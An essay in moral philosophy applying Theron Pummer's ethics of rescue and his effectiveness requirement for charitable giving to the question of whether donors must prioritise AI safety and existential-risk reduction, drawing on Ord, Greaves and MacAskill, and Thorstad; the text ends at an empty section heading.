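# Theron Pummer's ethics of rescue and the priority of existential and AI risk

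## Pummer's rules of rescue and the case for reducing existential risk

The ethics of rescue is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when bystanders must help strangers in danger, how much they must sacrifice to do so, and whom they should help when they can't help everyone. It bears on charity because a donation can also save a stranger's life. Most people regard such donations as optional. Suppose they are right, and you may keep a certain sum of money. If you give it away anyway, may you give it to any cause you like, or must you give it where it will help most? And if you must give it where it will help most, could that be AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm?

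Theron Pummer is a professor of philosophy at the University of St Andrews who writes on obligation, rescue and effective altruism, the movement that urges people to use their time and money to help others as much as they can. His book *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) sets out when we must help strangers and when we must help more of them rather than fewer.

Pummer's account is non-consequentialist. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), he rejects the standard consequentialist view that everyone must always do whatever has the impartially best outcome. He says that outcomes matter, but so do constraints against harming, lying and stealing, and prerogatives not to spend one's life helping. He adds that duties to help are based on preventing serious harm to individuals in peril, near or far, rather than on promoting goodness as such. Most of the rescue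 cases would have the same answer on either basis, but existential risk may not.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

In the case Pummer calls Costless Rescue, a stranger faces a deadly threat and you can save them without sacrificing anything, so you must. In Costly Rescue, you can save the stranger only by making a great sacrifice, such as losing your legs, and you may decline.

Pummer explains the difference by distinguishing requiring reasons from permitting reasons. A requiring reason, such as the fact that an act would save a life, counts toward making the act morally required. A permitting reason, such as a large sacrifice to you, can make it permissible not to do what the requiring reasons favour, but it does not make anything required. The requiring reason to save the stranger is equally strong in both cases. Because the loss of your legs in Costly Rescue is only a permitting reason,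 it keeps the rescue from being required but leaves you free to make the sacrifice.

Muñoz's review of *The Rules of Rescue* illustrates this with a third case, in which you can save the stranger only by crushing the legs of an unwilling bystander. The reason against harming the bystander is a requiring reason, and it makes the rescue wrong. The rescue would not be wrong if it crushed your own legs instead. Muñoz thinks Pummer is right to treat permitting reasons as blockers of duties, and notes that nobody had said so as clearly before. But Muñoz finds it unexplained how a sacrifice on your part could stop a reason from requiring an act without making it favour the act any less.

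Permitting reasons can come from autonomy as well as from costs. Pummer holds that you may become a humanitarian doctor even if you would save more lives and be better off as a philanthropic banker. Becoming a banker involves no overall cost to you, but you may still choose medicine because the choice settles how your life unfolds. Muñoz objects that stealing a stranger's kidney to save yourself would also settle how your life unfolds. Pummer answers that autonomy gives no permission to violate rights. Muñoz replies that Pummer has no account of why autonomy has this limit, and would rather derive all permissions from rights over what is one's own. The two theories will mostly have the same implications for a donor deciding what to do with honestly earned money.

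Sinclair raises a more general doubt in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*. Pummer wants to defend effective altruism without relying on controversial moral theory, and Sinclair questions whether a defence based on requiring and permitting reasons can be that neutral.

### One stranger or two

In Costless Conflict, you can save either one stranger, A, or two others, B and C, but not all three, and you can make either rescue at no sacrifice to yourself. Pummer holds that you must save B and C, because the requiring reasons to save them together outweigh the requiring reason to save A, and you have no permitting reason strong enough to make up the difference.

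Pummer argues for saving the greater number without treating lives as interchangeable. In his view, reasons to save numbers of people are made up of reasons to save particular people. He therefore rejects the argument that saving both B and C is better than saving A because it is better than saving B alone, which is morally equivalent to saving A. He denies that equivalence because A and B are different people.

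If reasons add up like this, even a small addition should determine whom you must save. Suppose you can save either A's life or both B's life and C's finger. The requiring reasons favor saving B's life and C's finger, yet it seems permissible to save A. To explain this, Pummer introduces individualist permitting reasons. For each person you could save, you have both a requiring reason and a permitting reason to save that person. The permitting reason to save A is strong enough to make saving A permissible when the alternative would also save a finger, but not when it would also save a second life.

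The same idea explains why Pummer's rule for larger groups is cautious. He holds that saving N people is wrong when you could save 2N different people at no greater sacrifice, but he does not hold that saving 100 people is wrong when you could save 101 others. Suppose, for illustration, that each life has a requiring weight of 1 and each individualist permitting reason adds 0.2 in favour of saving that person.

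| You save | Weight in favour of saving them | Requiring weight on the other side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, instead of B and C's finger | 1.2 | slightly over 1 | permissible |
| A, instead of B and C | 1.2 | 2 | wrong |
| 100 people, instead of 101 others | 120 | 101 | permissible |
| N people, instead of 2N others | 1.2 × N | 2 × N | wrong |

Saving the 100 rather than the 101 is permissible only if the permitting reasons add up across people, as the requiring reasons do. A single bonus of 0.2 for the whole group would give 100.2 against 101, and saving the 100 would be wrong. Permissibility therefore depends on the ratio between the sizes of the groups. This is why Pummer's claims about charity concern options that are *much* less effective, and leave a donor free to choose between charities that are close in effectiveness.

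Muñoz makes two criticisms of this part of the book. The first is that individualist permitting reasons need more development. On Pummer's view, saving B and the finger is still the better thing to do, which strikes Muñoz as odd. It would be simpler to say that the reasons are only roughly balanced, so a slight improvement on one side doesn't tip them. The second, more fundamental criticism concerns philosophers who deny that numbers count and would flip a coin between A and the pair. Pummer answers several of their arguments, but Muñoz finds no new argument in the book that would change their minds, and without one the case for effective giving won't persuade them. This criticism seems fair, but it does only limited damage to the case, since most people who consider Costless Conflict already think the two should be saved. On the separate question of how far smaller harms add up against larger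 ones, Pummer is open to the view that they do so only when the harms are sufficiently similar.

### From rescues to donations

The question about donations depends on a case that combines personal sacrifice with a difference in the number of people saved. In Costly Conflict, you can do nothing, save A by losing your legs, or save B and C by losing your legs. You may do nothing, for the same reason as in Costly Rescue. But losing your legs is no reason to save A rather than B and C, since you lose them either way. Setting that loss aside leaves the same comparison as in Costless Conflict, where saving A was wrong. So saving only A is wrong here too, even though saving nobody is permissible.

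Suppose the sacrifice is money rather than your legs. You have $6,000, and giving it up would be a large enough sacrifice that you may keep it. One charity would use it to save one person, and another would use it to save two different people. You may keep the money, but it would be wrong to give it to the first charity. Pummer's effectiveness requirement says that it can be wrong to give a sum to a much less cost-effective charity rather than a more cost-effective one, even when giving nothing is permissible. He first argued for it in *Optional whether to give, therefore optional where to give?*, a 2014 post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, and then at length in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016). The article challenges the common assumption that if it is up to you whether to donate, it is also up to you where. It sets aside charities that do harm and assumes that the others all do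 some good. In the book, Pummer argues that the rule largely still holds when the people in need are distant strangers rather than victims of a nearby emergency, though a special tie to a cause can sometimes justify an exception.

This leads to an awkward consequence known as the all or nothing problem. It is easiest to see in a no-conflict case, where the larger group includes the smaller. You can save nobody, save B alone, or save both B and C, and you will lose your legs in either rescue. Saving nobody is permissible, but saving B alone is wrong, because you could save C too with no further sacrifice. If someone is willing to save B but is not going to save both, the only permissible option left seems to be to save nobody. A principle meant to get more people saved would then imply that this person should let B die.

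Pummer's solution is that saving B alone is wrong but conditionally permissible, meaning that it is permissible on the condition that you are not going to save both. It is wrong only because you could save both with the same sacrifice. If you set that option aside, the remaining choice is the one in Costly Rescue, where giving up your legs for one stranger is entirely permissible, so there is no reason to advise saving nobody. Similarly, a donor who is going to support either the less effective charity or none does wrong by supporting it, since the same money could have done more good, but has no duty to keep the money instead.

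### How much to give over a lifetime

So far the donor has faced one decision, but real donors face an endless series of them, and sacrifices too small to excuse anyone on a single occasion add up to an enormous one. Pummer asks readers of the Blog of the APA to imagine that every hour you can save a different stranger by giving up another hour of your time. Wanting an hour to yourself hardly seems enough to justify letting someone die. If you considered each rescue separately, you would therefore spend your whole life rescuing people, and Pummer does not believe that morality demands this.

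Pummer keeps the requiring reasons fixed, so the thousandth stranger has as strong a claim on you as the first. But past sacrifices strengthen your permission to stop, until even a small further sacrifice is enough to excuse you. Future sacrifices also count if you reasonably expect to make them, so you may help early, help later, or spread your help out. The inconvenience of staying constantly alert to chances to help counts too. Muñoz adds a limit from the book that a parent's medical bills can reduce what a person owes strangers over a lifetime, but commitments taken on by choice, such as a club membership, do not.

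Pummer suggests that a significant proportion of people must spend at least 10 percent of their lifetime resources on helping others. He offers 10 percent as a simple figure, familiar from tithing. His hunch is that many typical people in affluent countries would lose only a little well-being and autonomy by giving that much. How much a particular person must give depends on their income, living costs, expensive needs and disadvantaged relatives, and the boundary may be vague. Pummer pledged in 2011 to give 10 percent of his lifetime earnings.

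A donor who has already given a great deal gains a stronger permission to stop giving, but not a stronger permission to give less effectively, because donating the same amount is an equal sacrifice whichever charity receives it. Past generosity could weaken the requirement to give effectively only if supporting the more effective charity were in some way a greater sacrifice.

### The standard argument for existential risk

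Whether the effectiveness requirement favors AI safety work depends on how much good that work does, and on whether it is the kind of good that gives us what Pummer calls requiring reasons. An existential risk is a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. The usual argument for prioritizing these risks relies on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one.

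Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) make the argument in three steps in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. First, the future may hold very many people. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. Second, their interests count as much as ours, whenever they live. Third, we can change the odds of outcomes with lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, and advanced AI systems might also fix the course of events for a very long time. If £1 billion could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless by 0.001 percent, they calculate, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best near-term charities for people save about four lives for that sum. The comparison depends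 on the 0.001 percent figure, which is an assumption.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that we *must* take up longtermist work. Their principle is that we have to choose an act if its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Pummer's requirement is similar but less demanding of donors. He thinks people may keep £10,000 if giving it would be a serious sacrifice for them. If they do give it, the sacrifice is the same whichever charity receives it, and a ratio of 10,000 to four would far exceed the two-to-one ratio at which he says saving the lesser number is wrong.

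Pummer's theory does not bear on the first step, which is a matter of population estimates, but it could count for or against the second. Greaves and colleagues illustrate the second step with a choice between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people in a hundred years. This choice resembles Costless Conflict, except that the harms occur at different times. If distance in time matters as little as distance in space, Pummer's rule yields the same answer in both cases. But nearly all of the 10,000 lives in the AI calculation belong to people who will never exist if things go badly, and it is far from obvious that someone who never exists was ever in peril. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and suppose that the catastrophe would kill them all, the same £10,000 saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, fewer than the near-term charities save. Pummer's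 theory could also count against the third step, because the strong requiring reasons he defends favour help that will probably save someone, and a donor who shifts the odds of catastrophe by a tiny fraction will most likely save no one.

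## What Pummer has written about existential risk, AI and future people

Pummer has written about existential risk and future people, but only briefly about AI. His fullest discussion of existential risk is *Review of The Precipice*, published in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in August 2020. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reducing existential risk should be a major global priority. Pummer also mentions existential risk in passing in *The Rules of Rescue*. In 2024 he released a working paper on what we owe to people who do not yet exist.

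Pummer appears to have made no public statement on AI policy or on methods of alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. His University of St Andrews profile lists ten selected publications up to July 2025, none with AI or existential risk in the title. This is weak evidence, since the list omits even his review of Ord.

### Ord's estimates

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at one in six. He rated AI the largest single risk, at one in ten. Pummer summarises the danger as an AI system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and has goals at odds with human flourishing.

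Pummer calls the AI figure alarming and offers no alternative to it, but he questions how anyone should arrive at such numbers. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so Ord infers that nature poses a risk of less than one in 2,000 per century. Unprecedented events have no such track record. Pummer notes that a sufficiently sceptical method might put the total risk at one in 1,000 instead of one in six.

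The estimates are now old. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of them and said that none had changed much.

| Risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Direction by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |

Ord welcomed the fact that governments had begun to take the risk from AI seriously, but thought it was bad that the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. He thought the shift from game-playing systems to language models had both good and bad effects. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said he wasn't sure whether his one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. He considered it lucky that language models learn about human values from human writing and that they are not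 agents by default. Companies have since turned language models into agents on a large scale, so the second point matters less than it did.

Ord wrote in the book that even a one in 100 risk from AI would make it a key global priority, so his case doesn't depend on the exact figure. Most of Pummer's review is about why an existential catastrophe would be so bad, which partly determines whether Ord is right about this.

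### The philosophy that cannot wait

In Ord's plan for humanity, the first step is to reach safety. Once the risks are low and likely to stay low, people can begin what he calls the Long Reflection, a period for working out what the best future would be. He says there is no harm in starting on that question now, but "it is not the most urgent task."

Pummer says we need to answer some ethical questions before we reach safety from existential risk, because the answers affect which risks we should reduce or how much it matters to reduce them. He says the same of some questions outside ethics: how to estimate unprecedented risks, whether to treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, and how much weight to give to tiny chances of enormous gains.

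Ord could reply that the ethical questions make no practical difference, because nearly every moral view already tells us to prevent existential catastrophe. He gives five arguments that might seem to show this:

- A catastrophe could make people alive today suffer and die.
- It could prevent trillions of good future lives, along with future beauty and achievement.
- Past generations made great sacrifices for us, and we may owe it to them to pass the benefits on.
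- Humanity as a whole should have virtues such as prudence, as a sensible individual does.
- We may be the only rational beings in the universe.

Pummer accepts that a decent range of moral views converge on Ord's conclusion, but he thinks the list leaves out important ones. The third argument, which appeals to a debt to past generations, has a deontological flavour because it rests on duties that don't reduce to producing good outcomes. But such a debt is a small and untypical part of deontological ethics. Deontologists more often appeal to the doctrine of doing and allowing, on which causing harm is worse than allowing it, and Pummer thinks this doctrine may count against preventing extinction.

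### Deflecting the asteroid

Pummer imagines an asteroid heading for Earth. If we do nothing, the impact will destroy all life and leave the planet permanently uninhabitable. If we deflect it, life will carry on as usual, and many more people will be born with lives worth living, and many more with lives so bad they are not worth living.

Pummer says that if we deflect the asteroid, we are in a way causally responsible for the people who come later, including the miserable ones. We are not responsible in the same way for what the asteroid does if we leave it alone. Someone who accepts the doctrine could therefore argue that deflecting the asteroid is wrong, even if the good effects outweigh the bad. They could also argue, more mildly, that deflecting it is permissible but much less important than it first seemed, because there is a serious moral reason against it.

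Pummer offers this as an argument that defenders of the doctrine might make, but it has a weak point. A surgeon who saves a young woman's life is in a way causally responsible for all her descendants, some of whom may have terrible lives. Few people would say that the surgeon had harmed those descendants in the doctrine's sense, because many other people's choices intervene, as they would in the asteroid case.

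The argument is even weaker when the threat is AI. Nobody causes the asteroid to hit, but a company that built an AI system that killed everyone would have caused the harm, and the doctrine would count heavily against building it. A donor who pays for safety research is trying to stop other people from doing harm.

### The procreation asymmetry

Pummer's second challenge comes from the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a life worth living is not in itself good, while creating a life not worth living is bad. Both consequentialists and deontologists have accepted this asymmetry.

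Some defenders of the asymmetry argue that, as far as possible future people are concerned, preventing extinction makes things much worse. If humanity survives, very many people will have lives not worth living, which on this view is very bad. Very many others will have lives worth living, but on this view that is not good, so it cannot make up for the badness. These philosophers may add that beauty, achievement and debts to past generations don't justify so much misery. If humanity had the prudence that Ord wants it to have, it might even choose a peaceful extinction, for example through globally coordinated mass sterilisation.

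The obvious reply is that an actual extinction event would probably kill billions of people whose lives were worth continuing. Defenders of the asymmetry can agree that this would be very bad but argue that trillions of future lives not worth living would be worse, or that the complaints of the people living them would together outweigh those of the people who died.

The argument depends most on the claim that happy lives can't offset miserable ones, which the asymmetry doesn't strictly entail. Happy lives might justify some of the misery that comes with them even if they give us no reason to create anyone. Pummer doesn't discuss this possibility in the review, but he makes it central to his 2024 paper.

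### Permanent dystopia and AI

Defenders of the asymmetry who would welcome a peaceful extinction would still be horrified by a permanent dystopia, in which people keep being born into terrible lives. Pummer therefore suggests that avoiding permanent dystopia is important on a wider range of moral views than reducing total existential risk is.

He then makes his one distinctive remark about AI. Among existential risks that could lead to either extinction or dystopia, he writes, "the risk of a permanent dystopia seems proportionately higher in the case of AI."

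This is a claim about proportions. Suppose an asteroid catastrophe would nearly always mean extinction, while one in four AI catastrophes would leave people alive in a dystopia. Dystopia would then make up a larger share of the risk from AI, even though extinction would still be the more likely result in both cases. Pummer gives no figures and doesn't say why he thinks the share is larger for AI. One plausible reason is that advanced AI could help keep a terrible regime in power indefinitely.

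Pummer uses the remark to show that ethics affects which risks we should reduce first, but he doesn't conclude that AI should come first. The remark does suggest a reason to work on AI that people could accept even if they saw nothing bad in a peaceful extinction. It would be a reason to prevent dystopia in particular. A project that makes extinction less likely may not reduce the risk of dystopia, and may even increase that risk by keeping people alive in a world that has gone wrong.

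### Ord's two replies

Ord has two replies for people who accept the asymmetry. The first is that humanity should survive because our descendants might travel through the universe and relieve the suffering of alien life. Pummer answers that this would mean creating miserable human lives as a means of helping aliens, which deontologists would strongly resist. Moderate deontologists allow us to cause some suffering when necessary to prevent much more. But there is only a chance that suffering aliens exist and that we could help them, and it is unclear how strong a reason that chance gives us.

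Ord's second reply is that we should keep our options open. Even if we are fairly confident of the asymmetry, we might be wrong, and then extinction would permanently lose us a wonderful future. If humanity survives and later becomes sure that the asymmetry is correct, it can still choose a peaceful extinction.

Pummer objects that survival can close off options too, because humanity might get locked into a terrible future. He describes one in which everyone experiences nothing but misery for centuries, and then humanity goes extinct. Such a future would be extremely bad on almost any moral view.

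Moral uncertainty makes the problem worse. Pummer thinks there is some chance that no number of wonderful lives can compensate for certain kinds of misery. If so, a future that looks excellent, in which trillions of people in every century have wonderful lives and one person has a miserable one, could be extremely bad. Even if some number can compensate, it may well be large.

The possibility of lock-in doesn't refute the appeal to open options. Extinction closes off every other future with certainty, whereas survival only risks lock-in, so survival may still be the better bet. Pummer shows that we have to compare the probabilities and the stakes to know whether it is, and he allows that the full calculation might favour avoiding extinction by only a narrow margin. He doesn't say anywhere in the review that we should stop trying to prevent extinction, and he ends by recommending Ord's book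 as the best starting place for philosophers who want to join the work.

### Passing mentions in *The Rules of Rescue*

Pummer says very little about existential risk, AI or future people in *The Rules of Rescue*. On page 187, he includes charities that work on existential risks, including AI, in a list of ways to help others. On page 195, he says that the "others" we help may include possible future persons. In a note on page 208, he refers readers to work on the long-term future and on cluelessness, the problem that we may be unable to tell whether our acts will do more good than harm in the long run.

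These passages show that Pummer counts work on AI risk as a way of helping, but they don't show that it is among the most effective ways, as the effectiveness requirement would demand. When Pummer announced the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, he didn't mention AI, existential risk or future people. The book's remark about future persons leaves open how strong our reasons to help them are.

### Future happiness and future suffering

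Pummer first gave *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024) as the Parfit Memorial Lecture at Oxford. In it, he asks whether the trillions upon trillions of happy people who might live in the far future give us an overwhelming moral reason to avoid extinction. He accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that the happiness of possible future people is a source of that pressure.

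Pummer's view is person-affecting: the reasons for and against an act depend on what particular individuals could say for or against it from their own points of view. Suppose one button would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and another would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. If you don't press Eve's button, she never exists, so nobody has a complaint. If you press Zeke's, he will have a complaint against you. On this view, future suffering therefore gives us requiring reasons not to create people, but future happiness gives us no requiring reason to create them.

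By themselves, these two claims would make it wrong to have almost any child, because almost every life contains some suffering. Pummer avoids this by adding that future happiness provides a permitting reason. Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her suffering provides a requiring reason not to create her, but her happiness provides a permitting reason strong enough to make creating her permissible.

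Pummer also thinks the happiness of some people can help to justify the suffering of others. In his view, you may create billions of very happy people on a distant planet even if you can't do so without also creating one slightly miserable person. He suspects that this holds even if that person is Zeke, but not if the others would be only marginally happy, however many there are. He thus disagrees with the philosophers in his review who hold that happy lives can't offset miserable ones. He keeps the asymmetry without concluding that it would be wrong to let humanity go on.

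The paper's main subject is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. If we cut carbon emissions, different people will be alive in two centuries than if we carry on as before. So if we carry on, and the people who are born have worse lives than the others would have had, but lives still worth living, it seems that none of them can complain, since they would otherwise never have existed.

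Pummer's solution relies on suffering. Suppose you can create no one, create Amy, or create Bobby, who would have the same 60 years of happiness as Amy but no suffering. Amy's suffering is a requiring reason not to create her. Her happiness can't justify choosing her over Bobby, because he would be just as happy. Creating her is therefore wrong, even though creating no one is permissible. The all or nothing problem has the same structure.

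In another essay, *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer seems to give the happiness of possible people more weight. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"*, his argument suggests that failing to create someone can be as bad as cutting an existing person's life short. He can hold both views if something can be worse for a possible person without giving that person a complaint. In the 2024 paper he makes no claims about how good or bad outcomes are, and says that improving the world is never enough by itself to make an act required.

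On the 2024 view, the suffering of future people in an AI dystopia gives us requiring reasons to prevent it. If AI would instead kill everyone, the requiring reasons to prevent that come mainly from the people who would die. The happy lives that would never begin give us no requiring reasons, although the longtermist calculation depends almost entirely on them.

Future people may even weaken the case for preventing extinction. Pummer intends his view to cover allowing lives to come into existence as well as creating them, though he says the requiring reasons may be weaker when we only allow it. If we prevent extinction, we allow trillions of lives that contain at least some suffering, which gives us requiring reasons against preventing extinction. Future happiness may be enough to make preventing extinction permissible, but it would be required only if the claims of the eight billion people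 alive today outweighed the claims based on future suffering. Minor pains might never together outweigh a death, but severe suffering might, and a long enough future could contain a great deal of it.

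## Whether donors must choose existential risk over other causes

On Pummer's 2024 view, most of the requiring reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe come from people who are already alive. Nearly all of these people live far from any given donor, and the catastrophe may be decades away. If distance or delay weakened their claims, a donor would have less reason to choose AI safety over a cause closer to home.

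### Distance in space and time

Pummer tests whether distance affects the duty to help with a case that Sinclair sets out in full. You are hiking in a foreign country when a red dot on your phone's map shows an emergency. Behind a tall brick wall, a boulder is hurtling towards a trapped stranger. You can't reach the stranger, but if you tap a button and pay a certain sum, a bulldozer will stop the boulder. Many other people could pay, but you are certain that none of them will. The stranger is 10 feet away in Near and 1,000 miles away in Far. Pummer thinks that if you must pay in Near, you must pay the same sum in Far. In Near v. Far, the two emergencies compete for your help, and the extra distance still doesn't seem to weaken your requiring reason to help.

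Pummer provisionally concludes that distance itself makes no moral difference. Real emergencies at different distances usually differ in other ways too, because a nearby victim is easier to see and you can be surer that your help will arrive. Pummer therefore compares cases that differ only in distance, and he finds no pair in which it matters morally, though someone could still come up with one. He reaches the same conclusion about whether you see a live video of the stranger screaming, whether other people could help, and whether the danger results from injustice. Igneski, in a review of *The Rules of Rescue*, objects that explanations built on such cases are of limited value to readers who don't share Pummer's intuitions.

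Near v. Far rules out a large discount for distance but not a small one. If distance slightly reduced the far stranger's weight, say from 1 to 0.9 on the illustrative weights used earlier, individualist permitting reasons would still make it permissible to save either stranger. A small discount hardly matters for donors, because Pummer's rule is meant for charities that differ in effectiveness by a factor of two or more.

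Pummer doesn't apply this test to distance in time in the book, but it is easy to construct a pair of cases that does. In Soon, the boulder will fall in ten minutes onto someone aged 60. In Later, it will fall in 50 years onto someone who is ten now and will be 60 then. In both cases, you can pay for a barrier that would stop it. For a fair comparison, the barrier must be as certain to work in Later as in Soon, and there must be no prospect of anyone else moving the boulder in the meantime. It is then hard to see why the 50 years should matter.

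Real delays also bring uncertainty, and Pummer does discount a requiring reason by the chance that your effort won't save the person. If there is an even chance that the barrier will have rusted away in 50 years, your reason to pay for it is half as strong. Work on AI risk is highly uncertain in this way, since today's research may not apply to the systems that turn out to be dangerous. With a real delay, whether someone ever exists may also depend on what you do. The ten-year-old will be under the boulder whether or not you pay, but the test doesn't cover someone who will be born only if humanity survives the next 50 years.

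Sinclair agrees with Pummer that no single factor, such as distance, explains why we judge donors less harshly than people who ignore a drowning child. But Sinclair thinks the two situations still differ, because donors usually haven't engaged with the people they could help. Suppose George, in New York, dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, whose aneurysm ruptures while they are talking. George must call an ambulance despite the distance. Now suppose a cyclist fails to notice a five-year-old who is about to fall into a river, though he would have noticed if he had been on the lookout. The cyclist doesn't wrong the child in the way George would wrong Roman by hanging up, because he doesn't deny the child the basic recognition that people owe one another. Sinclair suspects that most donors are more like the cyclist.

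The comparison fits people who have never thought about where their money could go. It fits less well someone who is comparing two charities and has estimates of how many lives each would save, and the effectiveness requirement is about that person. A lack of engagement also doesn't favour malaria nets over AI safety. The typical donor has never met the children who need nets. An AI catastrophe would kill the donor's own family, but most of its victims would also be strangers to the donor.

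### What people alive today stand to lose

An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, so a donor could have requiring reasons to prevent it without accepting longtermism. The earlier figure of 0.8 of a life saved per £10,000, compared with four for the best near-term charities, relies on Greaves and colleagues' assumption that £1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. A larger or smaller cut would change the 0.8 figure in proportion.

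| Cut in risk from £1 billion | Expected lives saved per £10,000, counting only people now alive | Compared with four lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 0.8 | one-fifth |
| 0.005 percentage points | 4 | equal |
| 0.01 percentage points | 8 | twice |
| 0.1 percentage points | 80 | 20 times |

If an expected life counts like a life saved for certain, the effectiveness requirement would count against AI safety in the first row and in favour of it in the last two. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten over a century, so the third row is based on £1 billion removing a thousandth of that risk. This doesn't seem absurdly optimistic, but nobody can measure whether a given programme achieves it. A donor who counts only living people can get either answer by changing one guess by a factor of ten.

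### Whether the future settles it

If we also counted the lives of future people, as a longtermist would, even the first row would seem to favour AI safety by a huge margin. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that this doesn't follow if existential risk is high.

Thorstad begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

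Suppose you can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*, where *r* is the risk per century. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century of human life, and this includes both this century and the chance of later ones. The gain is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, because *r* cancels out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. But if you cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is smaller when the risk is higher, because humanity will probably have a shorter future even if it survives this century.

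Thorstad doesn't apply this to the £10,000 donation, whose benefit Greaves and colleagues put at 10,000 lives. If we keep their cut of 0.001 percentage points and their ten billion people per century, but assume a 20 percent risk in every century, the benefit falls to about five lives. The other charity would save four, and the difference is too small for Pummer's requirement to apply, so the donor could choose either. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent per century, the benefit would be 1,000 lives.

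More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing existential risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in this century is worth half of the present century's value. If it grows quadratically, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

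Someone who thinks the risk is high can best respond by appealing to what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Saving humanity now would then secure a very long future. Ord's plan, which begins with reaching safety, relies on something like this. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. A donor who accepts it can still reach the enormous figures, but a high estimate of AI risk isn't enough by itself to justify them. The argument from people now alive doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because their deaths would be just as bad if humanity had only a short future.

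Longtermists often assume that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, so that only extinction has a permanent effect on how many people ever live. Standard economic models of fertility give this assumption mixed support. In some of them, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth, not on the size of the economy. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the world's factories, houses and other capital, the survivors would be about as rich per head as before and would have as many children as before, so the population would remain half what it would have been. In Malthusian models, where land and other natural resources limit the population, numbers do recover, but permanently increasing those resources would permanently raise the limit. Either way, preventing extinction could be extremely valuable and other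 causes could still do comparable good for the same money.

These models matter most to people who think that a larger future population is better. On Pummer's 2024 view, the prospect of more happy people can't settle the choice in favor of either cause.

### Several best charities

With estimates this unsettled, a donor may be unable to say that any one charity is best. Pummer allows for this in the book, where he says there may be an "upper set" of charities, each the best in its own cause area but none the best overall. One might prevent deaths from malaria, another relieve the suffering of farmed animals, and a third work on AI risk. Muñoz points to a note in which Pummer suggests that the top charities may be on a par, with the reasons for them only roughly balanced.

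The upper set gives donors only limited freedom to choose. Pummer thinks some causes are better than others, so the best charity in a weak cause may not belong to the set. A donor who settles on global health still shouldn't pick a health charity that does half as much good as another with the same money. Sinclair quotes Pummer's conclusion that people who give exactly 10 percent of their resources, the least he thinks many of us owe, must give it in the most cost-effective way available. If there is no single most cost-effective way, presumably any charity in the upper set will do.

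Whether AI safety ranks above other causes or shares the top place with them depends on why they are hard to compare. The reason may be moral, in that preventing a child's death, relieving an animal's pain and slightly lowering the chance that everyone dies are such different achievements. In that case, small changes in the numbers shouldn't settle which cause is best, although a big enough change might. For example, a donor who believed that £10,000 would save 10,000 lives through one charity and four through another could hardly consider the two charities on a par.

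Ignorance is a weaker ground for staying neutral. A donor who thinks £10,000 of AI safety work is equally likely to save 0.8 of a life or 80 has an average estimate of about 40, ten times the figure for the near-term charities. To stay neutral, this donor would have to deny that the evidence justifies any such odds. That position is reasonable for AI risk, which has no track record to consult, but the variation in estimates isn't enough to support it.

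### Special ties and choice of career

Even when one charity is clearly more effective, Pummer allows that a special connection to another cause can be a permitting reason to give there instead, as when someone whose brother died of leukaemia gives to leukaemia research. But according to Sinclair, Pummer argues that in a significant range of real opportunities to give, ties, costs and autonomy together don't defeat the reasons to help. It seems plausible that the brother's death could excuse helping one patient instead of two strangers, but much less plausible that it could if there were a thousand strangers.

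Such ties may also favor AI safety. Parents who believe that an AI catastrophe is likely within their children's lifetimes have a special connection to its possible victims, and a programmer who helped build AI systems may feel particularly responsible for making them safe.

Pummer's defence of career choice gives people more freedom in choosing a career than in choosing a charity. If you may become a humanitarian doctor when you would save more lives as a banker, you may presumably also become one when you would save more lives as an AI safety researcher, since either alternative would change how your whole life unfolds. Redirecting a donation changes almost nothing in the donor's life, so autonomy is little excuse for giving to a much less effective charity. It is also little excuse for a researcher who already works on AI safety and is choosing between two similar projects in the same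 office.

### Safety work that might backfire

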